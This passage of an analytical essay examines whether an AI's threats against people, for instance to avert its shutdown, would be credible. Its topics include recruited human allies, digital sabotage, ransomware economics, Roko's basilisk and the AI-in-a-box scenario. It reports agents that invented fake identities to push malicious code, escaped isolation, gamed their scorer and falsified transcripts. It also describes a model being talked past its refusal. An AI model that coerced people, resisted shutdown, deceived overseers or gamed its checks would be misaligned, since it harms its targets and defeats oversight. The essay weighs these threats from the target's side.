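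On the other hand, someone who acts only for money has no reason to attack a target who has yielded, if the AI has told him that it won't pay for the attack. So a paid ally, though less likely than a believer to act after a refusal, is more likely to hold off when the target gives in. With *q* at only 0.24, but a 0.95 chance that the ally holds off, the difference between *q* and *r* is 0.23, and the target in the example just about yields.

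The Stockholm killing also shows that an order can lead to violence without harming the target. ABC News reports that another recruited teenager shot dead Rio, a 16-year-old, in Stockholm in March 2025. Detectives told Rio's mother that he had simply been in the wrong place. Most people would worry about such a mistake harming their family or neighbours, though a target who thinks only of himself could treat it as a failed threat.

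### People who are under threat themselves

An AI could also try to force someone to act for it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026) mentions reports that recruiters used blackmail, among other methods, to control teenagers. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service warns that recruits who have to film their own crimes can later be blackmailed with the footage. According to Azernews' *Europe warns of teenagers drawn into online violence for fame*, members of one loosely organised online community reportedly use blackmail and psychological pressure to make teenagers harm themselves or others.

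An AI that coerces a human into helping it threaten someone else has to make two threats believable, one to the ally and one to the other person. The threat to the ally has to be something the AI can carry out by itself, such as publishing a secret.

An AI that can blackmail someone into running an errand may not be able to blackmail him into committing a serious crime. Suppose the ally rates the harm from exposure at 100 and thinks obeying lowers the chance of it by 50 percentage points. He should then accept any task whose expected harm to him is below 50. Photographing a building probably meets that condition, but arson, which risks years in prison, probably doesn't. He can also free himself by confessing, and the police may treat him leniently if he leads them to whoever was behind the order. He may lose his reason to obey if the AI disappears, whereas an ally who believes in its cause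 might carry on.

### People who don't know whom they serve

An AI may find it easiest to use people who don't know they are working for one. The three who burned the London warehouse didn't know whom they were doing it for. Russia has detained at least 240 minors in sabotage and terrorism cases since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and according to law enforcement, at least 205 of them had agreed to commit arson for money. Novaya Gazeta Europe, citing Mediazona, reports that recruiters typically presented the job as insurance fraud or a quarrel between businesses. *From "easy money" to murder* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that some recruits in Ukraine received calls from people posing as the country's security service.

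Recruiters can also exploit beliefs unrelated to their own cause. ICCT reports that after one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house.

Other recruits don't know what they are taking part in. According to Ukrinform's *SSU*, Ukraine's security service has warned that someone who accepts an offer to "just bring a package" to a public building may be carrying a bomb meant to kill him too. The service runs a chatbot where people can report attempts to recruit them. As more people hear such warnings, it becomes harder to find someone who will believe the offer is harmless.

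An AI that deceives its ally doesn't need to find someone who would knowingly hurt a person on its behalf. But the ally stays only as long as he believes what he was told, and he may go to the police when he discovers the truth. It may also be hard to make him wait while the victim decides whether to cancel a shutdown. If he thinks he is helping with an insurance fraud, for example, the AI would need to invent a reason for the delay.

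The people an AI recruits could also deceive it. According to the human rights organisation Memorial, war-related sabotage cases in Russia increasingly involve entrapment by the security service. Police elsewhere could likewise answer an AI's advert, and an ordinary recruit could accept the job without meaning to do it. The AI would then wrongly believe that its threat could be carried out.

### From errands and devotion to violence

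An AI agent with a budget can offer to pay people for ordinary tasks, such as collecting a parcel. If someone accepts, that shows the agent can find a person and give him instructions, which supports the first two statements on the list. It doesn't show that he would hurt anybody, because very few of the many people who would collect a parcel for a stranger would also burn down a house for one.

ICCT found that Russian recruits often began with simple errands for small payments, and that the tasks and payments then grew, sometimes ending in arson or explosives attacks. But its list includes only people who took part in an incident or a plot, and leaves out those who put up a few stickers and then stopped answering. We therefore can't tell from it how many people who run errands would go on to commit violence. An AI's recruits might stop sooner, because it has no state behind it to offer them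 protection or training. They might also go further if the AI is more persuasive than a human handler or can work patiently with thousands of people at once.

A user who becomes devoted to a chatbot is closer to a believer. He may talk to it for hours a day and be distressed at the thought of losing it, which could lead him to protest against a shutdown or perhaps send angry messages to the person responsible. To turn violent, he would have to hate that person or think that hurting them would save the chatbot, and he would need the nerve and ability to do it. Affection for a chatbot is poor preparation for this compared with the background of Dieter S., one of the believers ICCT describes. He had fought with a separatist militia in eastern Ukraine a decade before he planned attacks in Germany, and he was still in touch with his former commander.

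A user's devotion also depends on the chatbot's manner, which the developer controls. If a new version changes it, the user may no longer feel that this is the chatbot he wanted to protect. He could just as easily blame the developer for the change, which would make him angrier but no easier for the AI to direct.

An AI used by millions of people could hurt someone even if only a tiny share of its users were willing to commit violence for it. If one user in a million were willing, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 100 such people. But it would have to find them, and one of them would have to live near Kyle or be willing to travel. If it asked the wrong people, some would report it.

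### Invented allies

An AI with no human allies can still make it look as if it has several. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an agent do this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from those in which the public uses the models.

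One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. According to The Decoder, one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

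AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly as part of this one agent's sustained activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agent sent messages and files to real people and left public notes inviting other agents to cooperate. Some of those agents later reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it judged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on people being alert. It couldn't say for certain when the agent understood that the people were real.

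The agent put social pressure on the maintainer by making it look as if other people agreed with it, but it threatened no one with harm if he refused. The incident still matters for threats because it shows that a current model can, without instructions to deceive anyone, invent supporters and make them talk to each other. If a target receives messages from five people who claim to serve the same AI, the AI may have written every message.

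Unlike the maintainer, who could examine the code and ignore what the supposed reviewers thought of it, Kyle can't check whether the arsonist exists. He has to ask how likely he would be to see the same evidence if there were no arsonist. An AI can write five menacing messages as easily without allies as with them, so the messages shouldn't change his mind. The photograph of his front door is better evidence, but the AI might have found an old picture online or generated one. Suppose Kyle starts with a 10 per cent chance that the ally exists, and thinks an AI would send such a picture 60 per cent of the time if it had an ally and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. The picture raises the chance to 25 per cent.

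Kyle would learn more from something software can't fake, such as a note pushed under his door that night. But an ally would have to come to the house to deliver it, and a camera or a neighbour might see him. The AI would be risking its ally to prove that it had one, and Kyle would have evidence to take to the police before the deadline.

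## Can an AI threaten through digital sabotage?

Kyle's AI would need an arsonist to burn down his house, but it could delete his company's files by itself. Companies give AI agents access to email, databases and servers for their work, and an agent that can delete old records may also be able to delete current ones. Kyle has to judge whether the AI has access to anything important, whether it would misuse that access, and how quickly the company could stop it or repair the damage. He no longer has to guess whether a stranger exists, can find him and will obey the AI.

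### Under way, in reserve, or only claimed

An AI that threatens sabotage may already be causing harm that it can stop. It may instead have access that it hasn't used, or it may only claim that it could break in.

Once an attacker has taken down a company's systems, its ability to do so is no longer in doubt. The company still has to judge whether the attacker would restore them after payment, and how much that would save compared with repairing them itself. Suppose an outage costs 10 an hour, the AI demands 20, and the company believes there is a 0.8 chance that the AI would restore everything at once if paid. If repairs would take ten hours, paying saves an expected 80, so the company should pay. If they would take two hours, paying saves an expected 16, so it should refuse. A company with good backups can therefore resist such a threat without knowing anything about the AI.

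An AI that only claims it could break in has no leverage yet. Its message is like the emails from the Armada Collective copycats, and the target can judge it only by what he knows about similar senders.

An AI that has access to a system but hasn't used it is an intermediate case. It can do harm, but the target can't see that, and the AI may lose its access by demonstrating it.

### The demonstration problem

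Governments face the same difficulty. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) examines how states might use cyber operations to force concessions from one another. A state can parade its tanks and still use them afterwards. But if it shows a rival how it could get into the rival's network, the rival can shut it out, and without that proof the rival may not believe the threat. The paper concludes that cyber power is a weak tool of coercion on its own and more useful in combination with other kinds of power.

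The decision rule shows when proof of access helps an AI. The earlier target faces a harm of 100 and would lose 20 by yielding. He thinks an AI with access has an even chance of using it after a refusal, and he puts *r*, the chance of harm after yielding, at 0.05. Without proof, he thinks it 30 per cent likely that the AI has access. With proof, he is certain that it does, but he may cut off the access before the AI acts.

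| What the AI does | Chance that the target closes the access in time | *q* | (*q* − *r*) × 100 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers no proof | – | 0.15 | 10 | refuses |
| Proves its access | 0.1 | 0.45 | 40 | yields |
| Proves its access | 0.4 | 0.30 | 25 | yields |
| Proves its access | 0.8 | 0.10 | 5 | refuses |

Proving that it can carry out the sabotage gets the AI what it wants only if the target has less than a 0.5 chance of shutting it out. If that chance is above 0.7, the AI would have frightened the target more without proof.

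An AI that works for the company it threatens doesn't have to prove it has access, because the company granted it. The company can revoke that access at any time, but doing so also ends the work the AI was doing, and in a large company nobody may have a complete list of what the AI can reach.

Stolen data largely avoids the demonstration problem. A thief who shows the target a confidential file reveals that someone got in, and the target can then close the security gap but can't take back the copy. Blackmail with a copied file is therefore easier to make credible than a threat to shut down a system that still works.

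Valeriano, Jensen and Maness (2018), in *Cyber Strategy*, examined nearly 200 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and judged that around one in twenty produced a concession. They coded a concession when the target visibly changed its behaviour in the attacker's favour, and they recorded separately whether the operation had achieved its immediate aim. An operation could therefore wreck a rival's computers and still be coded as producing no concession.

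That proportion is a poor estimate of how often threats succeed. Many of the operations were espionage, in which the attacker usually hopes to stay unnoticed and demands nothing. Researchers can't record a concession that a government makes quietly, and an open concession may be a response to sanctions or military pressure. States also tend to demand a lot, such as a change of policy, which makes *C* large, whereas an AI that wants another week of operation demands much less. The research is better evidence that damage alone doesn't make a target comply than of how a company would respond to an AI.

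### Who did it, and did it work as planned?

A target who suffers an outage has to decide whether it was an attack and, if so, who carried it out. In November 2026 a little-known group called n0n announced that it had stolen data from two credit card companies and a large bank, and gave them 48 hours to respond. The National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* reports that the group leaked some of the data. The bank denied that it was a victim. It blamed its outage on a software bug and found no evidence of an attack. The group is said to have recorded 365 victims in three months, a number that would impress the next target even if it is inaccurate.

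An AI could claim responsibility for an outage it didn't cause, just as easily as a human group could. If a company's website fails every few weeks anyway, claiming the latest failure is almost no evidence that the AI caused it. An AI that names the system and the hour beforehand gives much better evidence, but it also gives the company time to prepare. The company could also mistake real sabotage for an ordinary fault, repair it, and never consider the demand.

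Sabotage also has unpredictable effects. The Israeli company Gambit Security studied a suspected ransomware operator who used Anthropic's Claude during intrusions into six organisations in June 2026. At an Australian energy utility, the AI tried to change the settings of a firewall, the device that filters network traffic, and the firewall then became unreachable. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes this as a mistake.

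Another Gambit investigation found more serious damage. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that one operator's AI agents ran 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. In one breach, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data. Some of the evidence consists of claims logged by the AI itself, but Sela also found stolen data on the attacker's server and malicious code on the victims' websites.

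Such accidents weaken a threat because they raise *r*, as a misfiring automatic device would, though they wouldn't matter much to someone who only wanted to do damage. If the agents destroy the data, the threatener also has nothing left to offer in return for payment.

### Why ransomware works better

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, and the attacker offers to unlock them for money. The attacker avoids the demonstration problem by doing the harm first. The victim can see that the files are locked, so he only has to judge whether the attacker will send a working key and whether the files could be restored without it. The attacker can unlock one file to show that the key works.

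Attackers who have only copied data can't prove that they would delete it. In Resilience's *Risk Briefing*, two speakers warn that paying doesn't guarantee deletion. They cite PowerSchool, which sells software to schools. PowerSchool paid $3 million and received a video supposedly showing the attackers deleting its data, but school districts later received new demands based on the same data. Resilience sells cyberattack insurance, so it has a financial interest in how its clients answer ransom demands, but PowerSchool's experience supports the warning.

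Coveware, which negotiates with attackers on behalf of victims, reports in *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) that 23 per cent of victims in its cases paid in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest quarterly rate it had recorded. Among victims who had only had data stolen, 19 per cent paid. The overall rate includes this group, so the rate among the other victims, most of whom had locked systems, must have been above 23 per cent. The average payment was about $377,000 and the median $140,000, so a few large payments pulled the average up.

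Victims seem to have become less likely to pay over stolen data since then. In *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, Uren (July 2026) wrote that payment rates for data extortion were falling, although attackers increasingly preferred it because it is easier and quieter than locking files. He explains that victims' backups had improved, so locking the files as well adds work for the attacker without making payment more likely.

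Coveware earns money by helping victims, and its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, so both benefit if people believe that well-advised companies don't have to pay. Coveware's cases also leave out victims who never asked it for help. Even so, its payment rate of about one in five is far higher than the rate for the webcam emails, where a rough calculation gave one payment per 32,000 recipients. The two groups of targets differ in many ways, but much of the gap is probably because the attackers in Coveware's cases had something real to threaten with.

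Ransomware groups also build a reputation by running public websites that name victims and publish stolen data. Ordinary blackmailers find this hard because their victims keep quiet. A listing typically means that the attackers tried and failed to get a ransom, according to The Times of Israel's *Tel Aviv-based firm helps uncover Russian-speaking hackers’ use of SpaceX’s AI tool*. The next victim can therefore see that other companies refused to pay and were punished for it, which may be useful to know if those companies are still in business.

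An extortion group that wants future victims to pay must also keep its word to those who have paid. An AI making a single demand has no record of keeping its word, and a developer is unlikely to let it build one.

### When people let an AI set the price

Criminals already use AI to prepare threats. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal operation it called GTG-2002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the criminals threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude helped to choose which data to steal, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

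In November 2026, Israel's Channel 12 reported a similar case, in which Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a major Israeli company. They had an AI agent study the files and estimate how much the company could pay. The agent settled on about $500,000 and helped them draft the demand. Israel National News' *How Russian hackers tried to extort $500,000 from an Israeli company* reports that the company's representative tried to bargain, telling the hackers that his manager would never approve such a sum and that experts put the usual cost of an attack like this at $60,000 to $80,000.

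The hackers gave his reply to the AI. It interpreted the reply as a sign that the company was open to negotiation, and advised them to present the ransom as "insurance" against the damage from a leak rather than a penalty. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il noted that nobody had disclosed the company's name or whether the hackers received any money.

The AI first estimated what the company could afford, but the company had to decide whether paying was worthwhile. A company that can afford $500,000 should still refuse if paying would reduce its expected loss by only $100,000. By comparing the ransom to insurance, the hackers could draw the company's attention to the size of that loss. But insurers are obliged to pay claims, and this company would have had no remedy if the hackers took the money and leaked the files.

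Gambit Security uncovered this case too. One of its researchers called good backups one of the best defences, since a company that can recover its systems doesn't need to negotiate. That is sound advice for locked or deleted files, but a backup doesn't stop anyone from publishing a stolen copy. Gambit has a commercial reason to stress recovery, because its product checks companies' backups for gaps, as Globes' *Israeli startup Gambit Security raises $61m* explains.

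FulcrumSec, a group that began operating around September 2025, uses AI to show its victims how much it knows. Uren describes its demand for $25 million from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The group claimed that it had stolen 700,717 files, including material on five undisclosed drug programmes, and that a team of AI agents had analysed some of the company's private models. It concluded that the data could save a competitor three to five years of work. Such an analysis makes the threat more credible, because only someone with the files could write it, and raises the target's estimate of the harm. FulcrumSec also sends polished AI-written reports to journalists and researchers to put pressure on the victim from several sides.

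The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware used AI agents to move through victims' networks and collect passwords, but Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that people still broke in and deployed the ransomware.

The most automated case was also the least competent extortion. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, an operation in which an AI took over a company's database, encrypted it and wrote the ransom note. A person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first passwords, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. The AI did not keep the encryption key, so nobody could have restored the data. The note also gave a payment address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. JadePuffer had shown that it could do harm, but a victim who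 knew the data could not be restored had no reason to pay.

| Case | What the AI did | What people controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 2025 | helped steal data, set ransoms and write notes | the campaign and the stolen data |
| FulcrumSec, 2026 | analysed stolen data and wrote reports | the break-ins and the demands |
| Israeli company, 2026 | proposed the sum, helped draft the demand and advised on the reply | the stolen files and the decision to follow the advice |
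| Aur0ra, 2026 | moved through networks and collected passwords | the break-ins and the ransomware |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | encrypted the data and wrote the note | the choice of victim and the first access |

People started all of these operations and decided what they wanted from them. The victims had to judge whether criminals would carry out a threat, and criminals who publish stolen data have an obvious reason to punish victims who refuse. A victim can't assume that an AI acting for itself would have the same reason.

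The AI sometimes objected. During one of the June intrusions, Claude refused to continue after recognising that it was accessing an organisation's live system without confirmed authorisation. The operator opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied. A target would therefore be unwise to rely on such refusals, at least while a person can keep asking.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changes

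In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when some of them, without anyone telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

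Although the agents threatened nobody, anyone who has read about the attack now has reason to take other AIs' claims more seriously, including bluffs. A manager who receives such a threat can no longer reasonably think, as he could have before July, that no AI is able to break into a well-run technology company without human direction.

How much this should change his answer depends on a second estimate. *m* is the chance that systems like the sender can break into companies, multiplied by the chance that, if they can, this one has got into his. If the news raises the first chance from 0.1 to 0.8 and he puts the second at 0.05, *m* rises from 0.005 to 0.04. If he is sure that a capable AI would act after a refusal and would leave him alone if he yielded, he should yield only when *m* is above *C*/*H*. With a harm of 100 and a loss of 20 from yielding, that threshold is 0.2, so he should refuse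 both before and after the news. If he would lose only 2 by yielding, the threshold is 0.02, so he should refuse before the news and yield after it.

The news helps a bluffing AI because its target can't tell it apart from a capable one. But the target can still consider whether the AI has similar resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A customer-service chatbot that can only write replies can't work with other agents in this way, even if it runs on an equally capable model.

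Other attacks in late 2026 show that much also depends on the target. An autonomous agent spent two weeks trying to break into the AI company Perplexity and got nothing, while related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). This account came from Perplexity itself, and companies have more reason to publicise attacks they stop than attacks they don't. A manager who hears mainly about successful defences may overestimate his safety, although spectacular break-ins also get more attention than routine failed attacks.

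The investigation also gives targets a reason to be careful about relying on an AI's own logs. The OpenAI agents worked out how to falsify parts of their transcripts, the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Kyle might search his AI's logs and see no sign that it had copied anything. If his belief that the threat was genuine began at 0.4, and his search would miss half of the AIs that really had his files, finding nothing would lower his belief only to 0.25. He would do better to check records that the AI can't change.

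The attack is weaker evidence about willingness. The agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their task, so an instruction to stay within limits may not restrain such systems. However, they attacked because they expected it to improve their score. An AI whose demand has been refused may have nothing to gain by doing harm, and the events of July don't show what it would do then.

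### When a digital harm reaches people

Some of the most frightening threats concern computers that other people's lives depend on. According to a Czech news report, EuroZprávy.cz's *Google*, hackers attacked cooling equipment in European supermarkets and blood banks in late 2026, and the French authorities blamed Iran. An AI that took control of such equipment would have physical means.

An AI can also hurt people physically without controlling any machinery. In 2024, ransomware attackers locked computers and stole data at Synnovis, a company that carries out blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital's NHS trust later said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors.

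Staff can often limit such harm by working without the computers. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Hospitals can keep records on paper and send patients elsewhere, though this is slower and carries some risk. An attacker in an office network may also be unable to reach the equipment, because careful operators keep the two separate. Suppose a power company thinks there is a 0.3 chance that an AI is in its office network, a 0.2 chance that it could get from there to the controls, and a 0.5 chance that staff would then fail to prevent a blackout. Multiplying these gives a 0.03 chance that the AI could cause a blackout.

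A threatener may also be less willing to carry out a more harmful threat. One who kills patients can expect a much more determined response than one who leaks files, so *K*, the cost of punishing, rises with the harm. This restrains criminals who want to enjoy their money and an AI that expects to keep running, but it would restrain an AI facing deletion much less.

But a 0.03 chance of a blackout is still alarming if a blackout could kill people. Even so, the power company usually has better options than obeying. It can disconnect the controls from the network, bring in extra staff and call the authorities. Organisations that received bomb emails in 2018 similarly evacuated their buildings instead of paying. These precautions can cause some of the threatened disruption themselves, though. A hospital that disconnects its systems because of a message may have to postpone operations, even if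 the AI that sent the message never had access to anything.

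## Does a claim of future power make a threat believable now?

An AI with no human allies and no access to anything valuable can still claim that it will one day be powerful and will punish those who opposed it. The target can't refute this by searching his systems, because the AI doesn't claim to have broken into them. He has to judge what the AI will be able to do in five or twenty years, and whether it will still have any interest in him.

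### What has to come true

The AI will carry out this threat only if:

1. it gains enough power to punish him;
2. it still exists by then, or another AI considers itself bound by its word;
3. that AI knows he refused;
4. it punishes him although it has nothing left to gain.

Suppose the target thinks the AI has a 5 per cent chance of gaining the power. He gives the other three statements chances of 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and these multiply to 10 per cent. If the punishment would be a loss of 1,000, his expected loss from refusing is 5% × 10% × 1,000, or 5. He would lose 20 by yielding, so he refuses. With his other estimates unchanged, he would yield only if he thought the AI had more than a 20 per cent chance of gaining the power.

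Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives three reasons to expect AIs to grow stronger. Developers keep training them with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs will increasingly help to improve other AIs. These are reasons to expect that some AI will become powerful, but they don't show that it will be the one that sent the threat. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some AI will be able to punish people at will, and that ten families of models, including the sender's, are equally likely to produce it. The sender's family then has a 5 per cent chance of producing it.

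The AI also has to exist long enough to gain the power it claims it will have. Developers replace their models often, and a successor with different goals has no obvious reason to carry out an old model's threat. Reading the threat in a transcript wouldn't necessarily give it one.

A powerful AI could probably find out who refused, at least if the refusal left a record, as Kyle's would in his company's email. It is harder to say who "opposed" it. The word could cover the engineer who switched it off, everyone who voted for stricter laws, and a user who closed the chat window. A target who can't tell whether the threat covers him doesn't know what he would have to do to avoid punishment.

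A distant punishment also gives the target time to change his mind. If the AI would forgive people who join it late, he can refuse now and join when it begins to look strong. Refusing to forgive them would leave anyone who has already refused with nothing to gain by joining and good reason to fight the AI. An AI that wants supporters later should therefore forgive, and people who foresee this have less reason to yield today.

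### Why not threaten something worse?

If the target's estimates stayed the same, the AI could make him yield by threatening a loss of 10,000, because his expected loss from refusing would then be 50.

Philosophers call the problem of such ever-larger stakes Pascal's mugging. In Yudkowsky's original version, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote it as a dialogue in which the mugger makes promises instead. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which contains ten livres, and offers to bring him 100 livres the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of that, so the promise is worth only a tenth of a livre. At the same odds, a promise of 20,000 livres would be worth 20, and he should hand over the wallet. But Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep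 the larger promise, and doubts that he has that much money. If the chance is below one in 2,000, the promise is worth less than the ten livres in the wallet, so Pascal can refuse.

The mugger then claims to have extraordinary powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal admits there is a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that this is true. That makes the offer worth 100 days on average, far more than his wallet, so he hands the wallet over. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to Pascal's earlier reasoning that larger promises are harder to believe. If Pascal had kept to that reasoning, his estimate of the chance would have kept falling as the offers grew.

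Larger threats are harder to believe too, as Schelling held, so naming a larger harm helps the AI only if the target's belief falls more slowly than the harm grows. His estimates might look like this:

| Harm the AI names | Chance of harm after refusal | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 2 |

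The AI does best here by threatening a loss of 10,000, and even that doesn't outweigh the 20 he would lose by yielding.

A real target's belief might not fall this fast. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a rule that would make it do so, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a "leverage penalty". Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone told that he can should doubt it in proportion to the number. Yudkowsky objected that such a rule could dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously. The rule also doesn't help Kyle if the AI threatens only him. Wikipedia mentions a simpler defence, refusing to state a probability first. Pascal told the mugger his odds, so the mugger could pick a number large enough to outweigh them.

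The target should also consider who might punish him for yielding. A rival AI could come to power instead, or a government could defeat this one and go after the people who helped it. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God, similarly object that a different god might punish believers. If the target puts the chance of punishment at 0.005 and the harm at 1,000 whether he yields or refuses, *q* equals *r*, and he would lose 20 by yielding and gain nothing.

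The two dangers needn't be exactly equal. He might put *q* at 0.006 and *r* at 0.005, because one AI has sent him a message and the rival is imaginary. Yielding then saves him an expected 1, which is still far less than 20. Someone who helps an AI escape its developer's control also risks more ordinary punishments, such as losing his job or going to prison.

### Roko's basilisk

Once the AI is in power, it gains nothing by punishing people for old refusals. Backward reasoning reveals this problem in any threat. A user called Roko posted the best-known attempt to get around the problem on the blog Less Wrong in July 2010.

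LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes the post in which Roko suggested that a future AI built to serve human values might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of this punishment would make people give more, which would make a good outcome, and so the AI itself, more likely. The AI never sends a message. People work out the threat for themselves, and merely understanding the argument would supposedly put them at risk. The idea is therefore named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko thought it was a reason not to build such an AI, and wasn't trying to raise money.

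His argument depends on how the AI makes decisions. According to causal decision theory, the most popular account among specialists, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. Punishing someone can't change what they did years earlier, so an AI that followed this theory wouldn't punish them.

Yudkowsky had proposed a different decision theory for cases in which two agents' choices are correlated. Suppose two identical programs must each decide whether to cooperate. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets $15. Causal decision theory recommends not cooperating, because that pays more whatever the other program does. Yudkowsky's theory takes into account that identical programs make the same choice, so programs that follow it cooperate, and each gets $10 instead of $1.

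Roko applied the idea to threats. Suppose Alice, who lives now, knows the exact source code of Bob, an AI that doesn't exist yet. She can correctly predict whether Bob will punish her for refusing him. If he will, she has a reason to obey him before he exists. Bob can't cause her to do anything, but he does better by being the kind of agent that punishes refusal.

Most people on the site rejected this. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that alternatives to causal decision theory weaken the simple reply that Bob has no incentive to punish. But he pointed out that Bob would much rather Alice believe in the punishment than use any resources to carry it out. Alice would need very detailed knowledge of Bob to rule out such a bluff, and Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, had enough. Alice could also decide in advance to ignore blackmail while still accepting trades that benefit both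 sides.

The lack of knowledge seems enough to keep ordinary threats from being believed. Someone who reads a chatbot's message knows far less about its distant successors than Alice knows about Bob, and even the chatbot's developer can't work out their decisions from its code. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting post, finds the usual reasons for dismissing the argument inconclusive and suggests that it may already have "ensnared" people. The post is partly about how knowing about an argument changes what people do, which can happen whether or not any AI would carry out the punishment. Roko wrote that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had suffered terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous.

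### The AI in a box

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, devised a threat that doesn't depend on the AI ever becoming powerful in the outside world. An AI confined to a computer can communicate with its guard, Dave, only through text. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside the computer and put them in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. Each copy that decides not to release it will be tortured for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

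If Dave thinks he is equally likely to be the original or any one of, say, three million copies, his chance of being the original is only about one in three million. He could therefore already be at the AI's mercy.

Yudkowsky replied that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. An AI that could copy him accurately would foresee this and have no reason to threaten him. An AI that couldn't foresee it couldn't make accurate copies of him either, so its threat would be a bluff. Pressing the button doesn't protect copies the AI has already tortured, though. The AI could say that it acted on a prediction of Dave's choice before it spoke to him.

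Dave also has more practical reasons to doubt the threat. To copy him, the AI would need detailed information about his brain, and it has only exchanged text with him. Simulating millions of people for a thousand years each in a few minutes would take enormous computing power. If Dave refused, torturing the copies would waste power that the AI could use to plan another way out. Dave can't see the copies, so the AI would lose nothing by lying about them. It could say that it will make the copies later, if it ever escapes by other means, but that would again be a claim of future power.

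Armstrong also asks what Dave should do if he knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. This knowledge would remove most of his doubts about whether the AI would carry out its threat. His best protection would then be a reputation for never giving in, provided that the AI considered that reputation before making the threat.

### A threat that warns the target

An AI that threatens to punish people once it is powerful also tells them that it isn't powerful yet. They learn that it is hostile while they can still switch it off.

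Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. In James Fearon's model, two sides can fight over something valuable or agree to divide it. Fighting destroys part of the prize, so if the two sides agree about who would probably win and can trust each other to keep a deal, there is always a division that both prefer to fighting. Robert Powell and others studied what happens when one side is growing stronger. That side may promise to be generous later, but nothing holds it to the promise once it is stronger. The weakening side may therefore do better by attacking first.

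Suppose humans and AIs divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A fight destroys a fifth of the prize, and whoever wins a fight in the first period gets what is left in both. Humans have a 0.9 chance of winning in the first period and a 0.2 chance in the second. If they fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44. If they wait, the AIs could expect 0.64 from fighting in the second period, so they would leave humans at most 0.36. Even if the AIs gave up the whole prize in the first period, humans would get at most 1.36 by waiting, so they should fight at once. If humans' chance of winning stayed at 0.9, the AIs could expect only 0.08 from a fight in the second period. Humans could then get up to 0.92 in each period through a deal, and neither side would want to fight.

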